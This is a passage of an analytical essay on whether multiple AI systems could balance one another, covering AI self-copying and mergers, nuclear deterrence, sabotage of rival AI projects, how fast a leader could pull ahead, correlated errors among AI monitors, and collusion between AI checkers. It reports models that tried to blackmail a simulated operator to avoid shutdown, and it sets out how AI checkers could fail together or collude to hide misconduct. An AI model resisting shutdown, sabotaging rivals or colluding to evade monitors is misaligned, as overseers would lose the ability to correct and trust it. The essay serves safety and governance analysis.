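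**Copying.** A state can't double its population quickly, but an AI system can double its numbers as soon as it has the hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working around the clock, each at 100 times human speed. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligent AI could easily spread copies of itself through the internet, as computer viruses do.

Copying would also let AI systems gain more from conquest. Kaufman and colleagues expect a balance to be more fragile when a conqueror can easily turn what it seizes into more strength. Ancient empires needed governors and garrisons to do this, and conquered peoples attached to their own identity often rebelled. An AI system that captured a rival's data centre could delete the rival and start running copies of itself there the same day. Each copy still needs chips, however, and large collections of chips are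 hard to hide. Tracking chips would therefore be a better way to preserve a balance among AI systems than tracking the systems themselves.

States sometimes merge, as England and Scotland did in 1707, but most allies keep separate armies and interests, so alliances can fall apart and members can change sides. AI systems might be able to combine more completely. Two of them could design a successor that pursues an agreed mixture of their goals, then hand over all their hardware to it. This would solve the commitment problem, because neither would need to trust the other's promises.

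Rendall and colleagues mention the milder possibility that AI could help countries make binding commitments, which would be useful for both cooperation and coercion. Such commitments can prevent a war between rivals, but a full merger ends the rivalry, and after enough mergers only one system would be left, which is Bostrom's singleton. This is speculation about systems more capable than today's, but it shows that a balance could end without fighting, through a series of deals that suited everyone who made them.

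A state that expects to recover from defeat can risk giving way and waiting for better allies. Germany and Japan, for example, lost the Second World War completely but were rich and independent again within a generation. In the view that Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, the loser of an AI race could not recover, because the leader could easily destroy its rivals' defences and forcibly stop every other AI programme. A state that was falling behind and feared this would have one more reason to attack early.

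An AI system might expect people to shut it down. Rendall and colleagues describe how humans and an AI could then each have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate. Backup copies might make the AI less afraid of destruction, but also harder to deter.

### Would AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Whether a nuclear-armed state could survive losing an AI race depends on whether AI could make its nuclear weapons useless. Fearon thinks this is unlikely. He argues that nuclear weapons matter because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945 such a country would have needed a powerful ally. Fearon compares great-power conflicts before 1945 to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and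 skill, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the winner is whoever will accept the greater risk of nuclear war.

To change this, AI would have to enable either a first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate or an almost perfect defence. The strike would need to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. If it required 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, it would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. Attackers could improve these odds by sending several weapons at each target. But defenders could add decoys, cut their command systems off from outside networks, and choose their movements by tossing a coin, so that no enemy, however intelligent, could predict them without access to the coin.

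Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve. A country that feared one could build missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the enemy's territory along drug-smuggling routes. He admits he has no answer to an AI that can brainwash the people in charge of the weapons, although he doubts nuclear war would then be among the five biggest problems. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also expects AI to bring military advantages but thinks people can easily exaggerate both those advantages and the benefit of being first.

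Rendall and colleagues make two replies. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence beyond our present conception, and they answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has become a real risk. Their second reply is that a government may act on a mistaken fear. Even if a first strike could never work, a country that suspects its rival of planning one might be quicker to fire in a crisis. This seems the better reply, because it doesn't depend on what AI will be able to do. Fearon himself thinks such mutual fears are a more likely cause of nuclear war than a premeditated strike, and he expects that efforts to restore deterrence could be dangerous too.

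If Fearon is right, nuclear powers probably can't conquer one another with AI. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and neither do companies or AI systems. Nuclear deterrence also doesn't depend on rivals being evenly matched, since North Korea deters far stronger countries. The long peace between nuclear powers is therefore weak evidence that evenly matched AI systems would be peaceful. Fearon says he has no considered view on the danger from AI systems that act on their own account.

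### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have made the fullest attempt to adapt deterrence to AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one country is close to building an AI that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals will sabotage the project before it is finished, because they are in danger whether the country keeps control of the AI or loses it. A country that expects this has little reason to start. Deterrence then doesn't require a lengthy treaty, because governments only need to recognise how vulnerable their projects are.

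Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks. A country could start by spying on developers, then turn to secret sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil the training data or the model itself so that the AI performs worse than expected. It could next launch open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. It could then bomb data centres, though the authors think this is probably unnecessary, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

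They also explain why a country couldn't just protect its project. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Spies and hackers could still get in afterwards. They nevertheless want governments to agree not to build such protected sites, because even a rumour of one could cause panic. The agreement would resemble the limits the United States and the Soviet Union placed on missile defences in 1972. They would also like data centres to be far from cities.

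*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher who had earlier criticised the proposal with two colleagues, argues that the threat isn't credible. It says that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's AI is also unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point in AI progress at which to attack. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack everyone has seen, sabotage of an AI project would have to come in advance, based on a guess about what the project will become.

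Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of this. They expect most sabotage to be digital, so no country would need to bomb hundreds of sites. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, which would help hide an attack and limit the diplomatic damage. Countries could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections that would show which projects are dangerous. AI inspectors might eventually examine a rival's code and report only whether the project broke the agreed limits, without revealing its secrets.

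A country is more likely to carry out a cheap, deniable cyberattack than to start a war, so relying on hidden cyberattacks answers the worry about credibility. But such attacks may only delay the project, and Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether they would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. They say this could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and they point to the risks the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis.

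Sabotage that uses up little of the stake also lowers the threshold for attacking in Powell's inequality. If an attack and the response to it together use up only 0.02 of the stake, an expected loss of 0.03 is enough to provoke an attack. Governments might then attack one another's AI projects quite often, and peace would depend on the victims not retaliating more severely each time. Hendrycks and colleagues want every government to know the escalation ladder in advance so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. That could help, but a government that can't tell whether it was attacked, or by whom, also can't tell which step of the ladder it is on.

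Brundage instead proposes that countries first agree on safety and security standards and ways to verify them. A group of compliant countries would then threaten force only in extreme cases, after somebody had clearly violated the standards. This sets a threshold for using force, but it needs the kind of agreement that MAIM is supposed to work without.

MAIM also depends on AI projects being large enough to find. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually allow superintelligence to be developed on widely available hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades. They say it works only if rational governments control the most dangerous AI, so they also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states. They propose MAIM as a way for governments to stop one another from building a dominant AI, so it does little to restrain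 an AI that already has copies running outside its owner's data centres.

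## Will several AI systems stay evenly matched, or will one pull ahead?

Governments would have little reason to sabotage a rival's AI project if no project could get far ahead of the others. How far ahead a project can get depends on its head start and on how quickly AI capability doubles. A two-month lead might hardly matter if AI improves slowly but could be decisive if it improves fast.

### What a head start is worth

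Suppose the leader is L months ahead of its nearest rival, and capability doubles every T months for both of them. The leader has then completed L/T more doublings, so it is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

If capability doubles every four months, a leader two months ahead of its rival has a lead of half a doubling, which makes it about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every half month, the same two months amount to four doublings, or a factor of 16. The ratio then stays constant, because the rival improves at the same rate and remains two months behind.

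The Decoder reported an estimate by Lyptus Research that the length of hacking task the best models can complete, measured in human working time, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months too, so they can complete tasks about half as long. If the best closed model can manage a three-hour task, the best open one can manage about ninety minutes. The open model isn't necessarily half as dangerous, though, since an important break-in might take only an hour.

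The ratio increases if growth accelerates. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes four months, the next takes two, the next takes one, and so on, while a rival follows the same path two months behind. After six months the leader is twice as capable as the rival, after seven months three times, and after seven and a half months five times. Growth can't accelerate like this forever, but the gap could become very large before the acceleration stopped.

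Bostrom gives a similar example in *Superintelligence*. A project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that mainly drives its own improvement, then three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the project finishes, a rival that started six months later is still three months away from having AI that mainly drives its own improvement.

Diminishing returns shrink a leader's relative advantage. If capability rises by the same amount each month, instead of the same proportion, a leader that has worked for 10 months is 1.25 times as capable as a rival that has worked for 8. After 100 months, with the rival still two months behind, the leader is only about 1.02 times as capable.

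### How fast could AI improve itself?

An AI that improves itself grows exponentially if each improvement makes it proportionally better at finding the next one. Growth slows if good ideas become harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. The indirect evidence mostly points to diminishing returns. Developers have to multiply their training resources to get each further constant reduction in a language model's errors. Algorithms also seem to improve at a roughly steady rate, although the number of people and amount of money in AI research have grown quickly. But this evidence comes from research by humans, and AI researchers might not face quite the same limits.

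Training time also makes it harder for one developer to pull ahead. If training a successor takes three to six months, a developer with a two-month lead can't finish one generation before its rival starts on the same one. To pull far ahead, the leader would have to fit many generations into its head start. Some early writers on superintelligence expected this because they imagined an AI thinking at the speed of a computer processor and improving itself within hours. Today's models produce at most a few thousand words or parts of words per second, and they need chips and electricity, which companies take months or years to expand.

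However, an AI might not have to train a successor to get better. It could rewrite the software around it, such as its tools and memory, in an afternoon, or learn new methods as it worked. It is unclear how far such improvements could go. Attempts to teach people to think better have had modest results, but an AI might gain more because it could edit its own software, while people can't edit their own brains.

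### Turning a lead into a victory

A large lead is a decisive strategic advantage only if the leader can use it before its rivals catch up. Winning political power takes years, and so would earning enough money to buy up the world's chips and researchers. If the lead lasts only a few months, the quickest way to use it is probably a cyberattack. An AI that broke into a rival laboratory's computers could delete the laboratory's models, or plant small faults that made the next ones worse without anyone noticing. Whether this would work depends on how well laboratories can defend their computers against an attacker more capable than their own systems.

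A leader might also win slowly, by reinvesting its gains and growing a little faster than its rivals. Large companies and empires usually struggle to keep this up, because officials pursue their own interests and information gets lost between departments. Copies of one AI might share the same goals and exchange information almost instantly, so size might slow them down much less.

The main obstacle to a slow victory is that rivals can combine. If strength adds up, four rivals with a strength of 1 each can together easily beat a leader with 1.4, but not one with 16. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, experienced players often join forces against whoever is getting too far ahead, because they know the leader's advantage will grow. AI systems could also foresee this, and could negotiate much faster than the states that failed to unite against Rome or Qin, though each would still be tempted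 to let the others take the risks. If they did unite in time, the likely result would be a few powerful AIs in opposing blocs.

Many AI safety measures make it more likely that there will be several AIs, some of them misaligned. Suppose the first very capable AI has good intentions and the second is misaligned. Secure laboratories, limits on each system's resources and watchful governments would all make it harder for the misaligned AI to take over, but they would also prevent the good one from disabling it.

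Anyone who thinks a single winner would be worse might see a benefit in racing, because a close rival leaves the leader less time to act. But Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, points out that a tighter race also leaves developers less room to work on keeping their systems under control.

### The polarity problem

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "the polarity problem" to mean the question of how likely a single winner is, given at least one AI that seeks power and can plan strategically. In their basic model, A is the time the leader needs to carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival. D is the time the rival needs to build a defence, and L is how much later the rival starts. The leader becomes the only survivor if

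A < L + D

For example, suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. A rival that starts 15 days late has its defence ready on day 18, before the attack, and survives. If the rival starts 60 days late and an attack takes only 6 days, the attack is ready before the rival starts. Allowing for an uncertainty of a few days in each number, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the probability of a single winner at about 0.3 percent in the first case and almost 100 percent in the second.

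The time an AI takes to become capable of attacking doesn't appear in the formula because both AIs go through that stage, so it cancels out. Faster growth can still favour the leader by shortening A and D, even if it shortens both in the same proportion, unless it shortens the lag as well. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 20, and the rival is 60 days behind. The rival's defence is ready on day 80, so it survives. If faster AI halves the time for both attack and defence, the leader's attack takes 50 days and the rival isn't ready until day 70, so the leader wins.

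An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100 and leaving its rival alone at 60. If it values a failed attack at 50, it should attack whenever it has more than a 20 percent chance of success. If a failed attack is worth 0, because other AIs would retaliate or refuse to trade, it needs more than a 60 percent chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

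Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also find that an AI is less likely to attack if it doesn't know whether it is ahead. An AI that might be behind has to worry that somebody is already attacking it, so it does better to build a defence. Fearon's theory of war, by contrast, treats hidden information as a cause of conflict, because it can keep rivals from striking a bargain they would like to make. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AIs won't bargain at all. They argue that a weaker AI has no reason to make concessions, since the leader could take them and attack anyway. If AIs could make binding agreements, secrecy might do more harm than good.

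Having more rivals also favours defence, because the leader must satisfy the inequality against each of them while dividing its resources. But the model assumes that a finished defence works forever, which favours the defenders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that more AI projects would make it harder for humanity to decide not to build power-seeking AI, or to find and disable it.

### How close are developers now?

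The leading companies seem to be closely matched. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Another 17 models took the lead between then and June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

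These figures count models, not companies, so they make the lead look less secure than it was. When o1 took the lead, it replaced OpenAI's own o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Epoch's scores suggest that OpenAI also led from December 2025 until at least June 2026, with one model after another, but did not pull away. By June, its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

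The lag between the best AI models and the best open-weight ones shows how quickly the best AI becomes available to everybody else. Epoch AI estimates this lag by finding the last date when the world's best model was not clearly better than the current best open one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, makes a similar comparison for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes a later estimate for hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days until open models reached earlier frontier scores.

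| Period or date | Ability | Source | Lag of the best open models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | General | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| January to September 2025 | Hacking | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| January to May 2026 | General | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | General | Raschka | 93 days |

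The estimates use different methods, so small differences between them don't mean much. Epoch's estimate of four months would rise to six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. Epoch also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train them harder for the public ones.

There is no clear sign that the gap is closing for good. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) projected from the trend on one popular index that the lag of open-source models would reach zero on that date. On that day, Raschka put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

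Reports from late 2026 disagree about whether the gap between leading models and their competitors is narrowing. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* describes a narrowing gap and reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that the lag of Chinese models, many of which are open, could grow to nine months. American rules have made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips abroad, and Western companies have made it harder to train other models on the outputs of theirs, a method called distillation. On an index that combines many tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. The index seems a better guide to a general lead than the financial test, although its publisher had recently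 changed how it works.

Access to chips also matters because only a few companies can afford the largest data centres. According to the June 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, the biggest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, and demand for running AI models appears to be growing much faster than supply.

Followers can still catch up with far less computing power than the leader used. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained its open model V4-Pro with about a seventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. V4-Pro reached almost the same score eight and a half months later. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Matching an old model is also easier than overtaking a new one. If AI systems do the research in the future, computing power will also determine how many of them each company can run.

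### What public rankings can miss

A ranking can only include models that outsiders can test. Epoch warns that its figures may understate the gap between closed and open models, because leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety or commercial reasons.

The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic let partner organisations use to find and fix software flaws before its public release. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Mythos may not have found them all, but the spike suggests that a model most people couldn't use was already having a large effect.

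Epoch AI places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. At the 5.7-month doubling time that Lyptus found, that lead would amount to a factor of about 2.3. But Anthropic wasn't alone for long. AISI tested both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, and counts them among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Open models may take longer to follow, and AISI cautions that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether they will match these jumps. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

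A bigger concern is that AI could do more and more of the AI companies' research. Planned Obsolescence accepts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of the same few months could make the leader's systems vastly more powerful than everyone else's.

Suppose the leader is two months ahead with a four-month doubling time, then builds an AI that cuts the doubling time to half a month. Its rival needs two more months to build an equally good AI researcher, and in that time the leader completes four doublings. The leader's advantage grows from 1.4 times to 16 times, and stays there after the rival speeds up too. Training time and the supply of chips might prevent such a large acceleration, and Planned Obsolescence says the outcome depends heavily on how fast progress becomes.

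The leader could also keep its best model for itself. Rivals could then no longer study its answers or train on them, as they now do to catch up, and its lead might grow. Public rankings would still compare older models, and could show a close race for months after the leader had pulled ahead.

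## Are AI systems different enough to catch one another's failures?

Even if several AI systems stay evenly matched, they can correct one another only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five of them check the same software, and each misses a dangerous flaw 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵), but if they always fail together, all five miss it once in 10.

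### Five checkers with a common weakness

Engineers face the same problem with backup machinery, where one flood can stop every pump in a set. One of their tools is the beta-factor model, in which beta is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply it to AI systems that audit other AI systems.

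Suppose beta is 20 percent. Each checker misses 10 percent of flaws, so a common cause defeats all five in 2 percent of cases. In the other 98 percent, each checker misses the flaw for its own reasons about 8.2 percent of the time. The chance that all five miss it is therefore

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082⁵ ≈ 0.02

This miss rate is 2,000 times the rate for independent checkers, and adding more checkers of the same kind barely lowers it. Even fifty would still miss 2 percent of failures. Two checkers with no common weakness would together miss only 1 percent, so adding one different checker can help more than adding any number of similar ones.

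Even checkers with no shared parts may fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists explained that this happens because some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose a tenth of flaws are hard to catch, and each of five checkers misses 55 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Each checker misses 10 percent of flaws overall, but all five miss about one flaw in 200, compared with one in 100,000 if their failures were independent.

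### Why models resemble one another

A developer first trains a language model on a vast amount of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and behave well, a stage called post-training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, concludes that different company names are weak evidence that AI systems are independent, because companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes adapt the same base models, and use the same tests to measure progress.

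Post-training may matter more than the pretraining text. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a review of research on sameness in AI writing, reports that researchers have most consistently blamed post-training for making models' answers less varied. Training models on text that other models wrote makes this loss of variety worse.

Models can also learn from one another through distillation. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models' predictions of the next word, found that distillation made a model built on Meta's Llama more similar to its teacher, even though the two shared no parameters. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that agreement between models may therefore reflect something they inherited. So Western companies' restrictions on distillation may, as a side effect, keep models more distinct.

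Rival companies' systems may also depend on the same suppliers. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that two systems can fail together because they share tools, safety filters or the computers they run on, among other things. If two companies' agents connect to the outside world through the same software, a fault in that software can mislead both, even if their models are very different.

### Testing for the same mistakes

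Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Independent models have a κ of 0, and models that always agree have a κ of 1. For instance, two models that each get 80 percent of five-option questions right would agree about 65 percent of the time by chance. If they actually agree 79 percent of the time, κ is 0.4. The study used the probabilities that models gave to every option, which are more informative than the top answer alone.

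They applied this to 130 models' answers on two multiple-choice tests. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was stronger among models that had post-training, and a few models with an unusual architecture were not clear exceptions.

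Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent correct, although on the multiple-choice version the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. An AI inspector could therefore be most lenient towards systems that make the same mistakes it does.

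Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

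Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so neither included any of today's frontier models. Later work has found similar patterns on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

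Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent opinions such a panel is worth. He gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. If n models have errors with an average correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

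independent votes. Kohli measured r at 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72 percent of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. If the five software checkers had errors this closely correlated, the beta-factor model implies that all five would miss about 4 percent of flaws.

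Voting may be too harsh a test, because a single dissenting checker can be enough to raise an alarm. But Kohli's judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 questions, and somebody would have had to investigate each of those questions. All nine judges still agreed on a wrong answer to 29 questions. Some of these may not be real mistakes, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and people often disagree about such sentences.

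A checker also has to think of what might go wrong, and models may have similar ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 questions with no single right answer and collected 50 responses per question from each model. A program scored different models' responses as 71 to 82 percent similar in meaning, on average. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

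Those percentages are hard to interpret, because any two answers to the same question have a lot in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang's pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some effect remained. Schaeffer and colleagues had no comparable answers from people, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

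### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

The studies by Goel and Kim compare models with a baseline that mostly ignores how hard each question is. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) used a baseline that accounts for difficulty in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. Models might fail together simply because they all find the same questions hard.

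However, the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method treats those questions as hard and finds no unusual similarity. The researchers demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which looked unrelated when analysed alone but similar once other companies' models were added. They couldn't tell whether the models in the full dataset were independent or so alike that the method couldn't detect their similarity.

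A flaw that every AI checker misses gets through whatever the reason, but the reason matters for choosing a remedy. If the models miss it because they learned from the same material, a model trained on different material might catch it. If the flaw is hard for any model of that ability, different training data won't help much, and the task needs a more capable checker or a different kind, such as a human expert or a mathematical proof.

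### Where models differ

Some models seem to fail differently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks, and most did badly on the same ones, with an average correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini was only 0.12. Those were the two best models in the comparison, although Goel and Kim's results suggest that better models fail more alike.

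The same two families made much more similar errors on a different task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, with 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. It puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. By Kohli's formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. So two models that check each other well on one kind of task may barely do so on another.

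Model family doesn't always predict which errors will coincide, either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, and they were not clearly more alike within families than across them.

These tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning. Flaws in behavior, such as a willingness to deceive, might follow a different pattern. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published results of safety tests each had run on the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made more errors.

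The two companies' models therefore had different weaknesses, which is encouraging for Naam's proposal that developers use their AIs to check each other's. But Anthropic also found that models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down. It is unclear how reliably a model with that tendency would report it in another model. The exercise was also easier than the task many people have in mind for AI checkers, because human researchers designed the tests and interpreted the results.

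### What independence would cost

Using models from several developers is the obvious first step, and it helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a study in which AI agents wrote three versions of a program and the majority answer was used. The average number of failures fell from about 387 to 131. In another study, combining different models gave less than half the improvement expected if their failures were independent, and the choice of models mattered far more than the instructions they received.

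Giving AI checkers different information may help them catch failures more than using different models. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) tested pairs of AI checkers that decided whether to approve an AI agent's proposed actions. Two runs of the same model, reading from the same data source, both approved 74 percent of the unsafe proposals. The table shows how much each change helped.

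| The second checker's model | Same data source | Independent data source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 74% | 33% |
| Different family | 63% | 23% |

A second source helps only if it is reliable. When the researchers degraded all the sources at once, two checkers with different models and different sources still both approved 41 percent of unsafe proposals. Independent checkers may also all approve a dangerous program if the specification they share leaves out the danger.

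A panel of AI models can be made more varied with little loss of accuracy. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models judging sentences were worth only about two independent votes. When they replaced at most two members of panels made up of the five or seven most accurate models, their measure of diversity rose by 25 to 56 percent and accuracy rose slightly. The models they removed were among the six most accurate individually, while the replacements ranked fifteenth or lower. But they chose the swaps using questions whose answers they knew, which somebody looking for an unknown kind of flaw can't do.

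Companies may still prefer the strongest models to the most varied ones. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers used AI to rank applicants. Employers as a group hired the best people when they used the latest models, even though those models were more alike than models picked at random. If the same holds for AI checkers, each buyer has reason to choose mostly the same few products, and no buyer will pay for the variety that would protect them all.

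Building an independent model from scratch would cost much more than choosing among existing ones. The developer would have to collect different text, avoid distillation and design its own post-training. It would give up some of the cheapest ways to catch up with the leading developers, and its model might be too weak to notice the subtler faults in theirs.

Independence also depends on who controls the checker. Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that the audited company pays for most outside audits of algorithms today. They give their highest grade to an auditor that has an enforceable right of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than the company. A law could require this, but companies would have to reveal more of their secrets, and somebody would have to fund the auditors.

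Putting developers under different governments would protect against a single bad law or secret order that affected every system at once. But a foreign checker would need access to the systems it was checking, and a government that restricts a rival's access to advanced chips is unlikely to let that rival's AI examine its most powerful models.

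## Would AI systems collude instead of checking one another?

Two AI checkers built in different countries could have entirely different weaknesses and still let a dangerous program through if both notice the danger and neither reports it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) counts any unwanted cooperation between AI systems as collusion, whether or not the systems intend it. This definition is useful because it is hard to say what a simple pricing program intends. The paper points out that many methods for making AI safe, such as having one model look for faults in another, rely on the systems not cooperating.

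Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which companies agree to keep prices high. These agreements often fall apart because each company can gain by cheating on the others.

### Why agreements are hard to keep

Suppose n companies sell the same product at the same cost and agree to charge what a monopolist would. Together they make a profit of 1 each month, so each gets 1/n. A company that charges slightly less takes nearly all the customers and makes almost 1 that month. The others then notice and cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again.

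Let δ be the weight a company gives to next month's profit compared with this month's. A company with a δ of 0 cares only about today, and one with a δ close to 1 is very patient. Keeping the agreement is worth

(1/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 / (n(1 − δ))

Cheating is worth about 1, so keeping the agreement pays if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two companies need a δ of at least 0.5, ten need 0.9 and a hundred need 0.99, because each new member shrinks everyone's share of the profit but leaves the reward for cheating the same. Even when δ is high enough, the companies still have to agree on a price and be able to tell whether a drop in sales comes from cheating or from weak demand.

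For AI systems that are supposed to check one another, cheating on an agreement to collude would mean reporting a partner's misconduct. People can encourage this in ways that customers can't, by rewarding the AI that reports and shutting down the ones it exposes so that they can't retaliate. Suppose silence is worth 1 a month to an AI with a discount factor δ of 0.9, which makes it worth 10 in total. Any reward worth more than 10 would break the agreement, provided the AI wants something people can give it and trusts them to deliver it.

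### What changes when the parties are AIs

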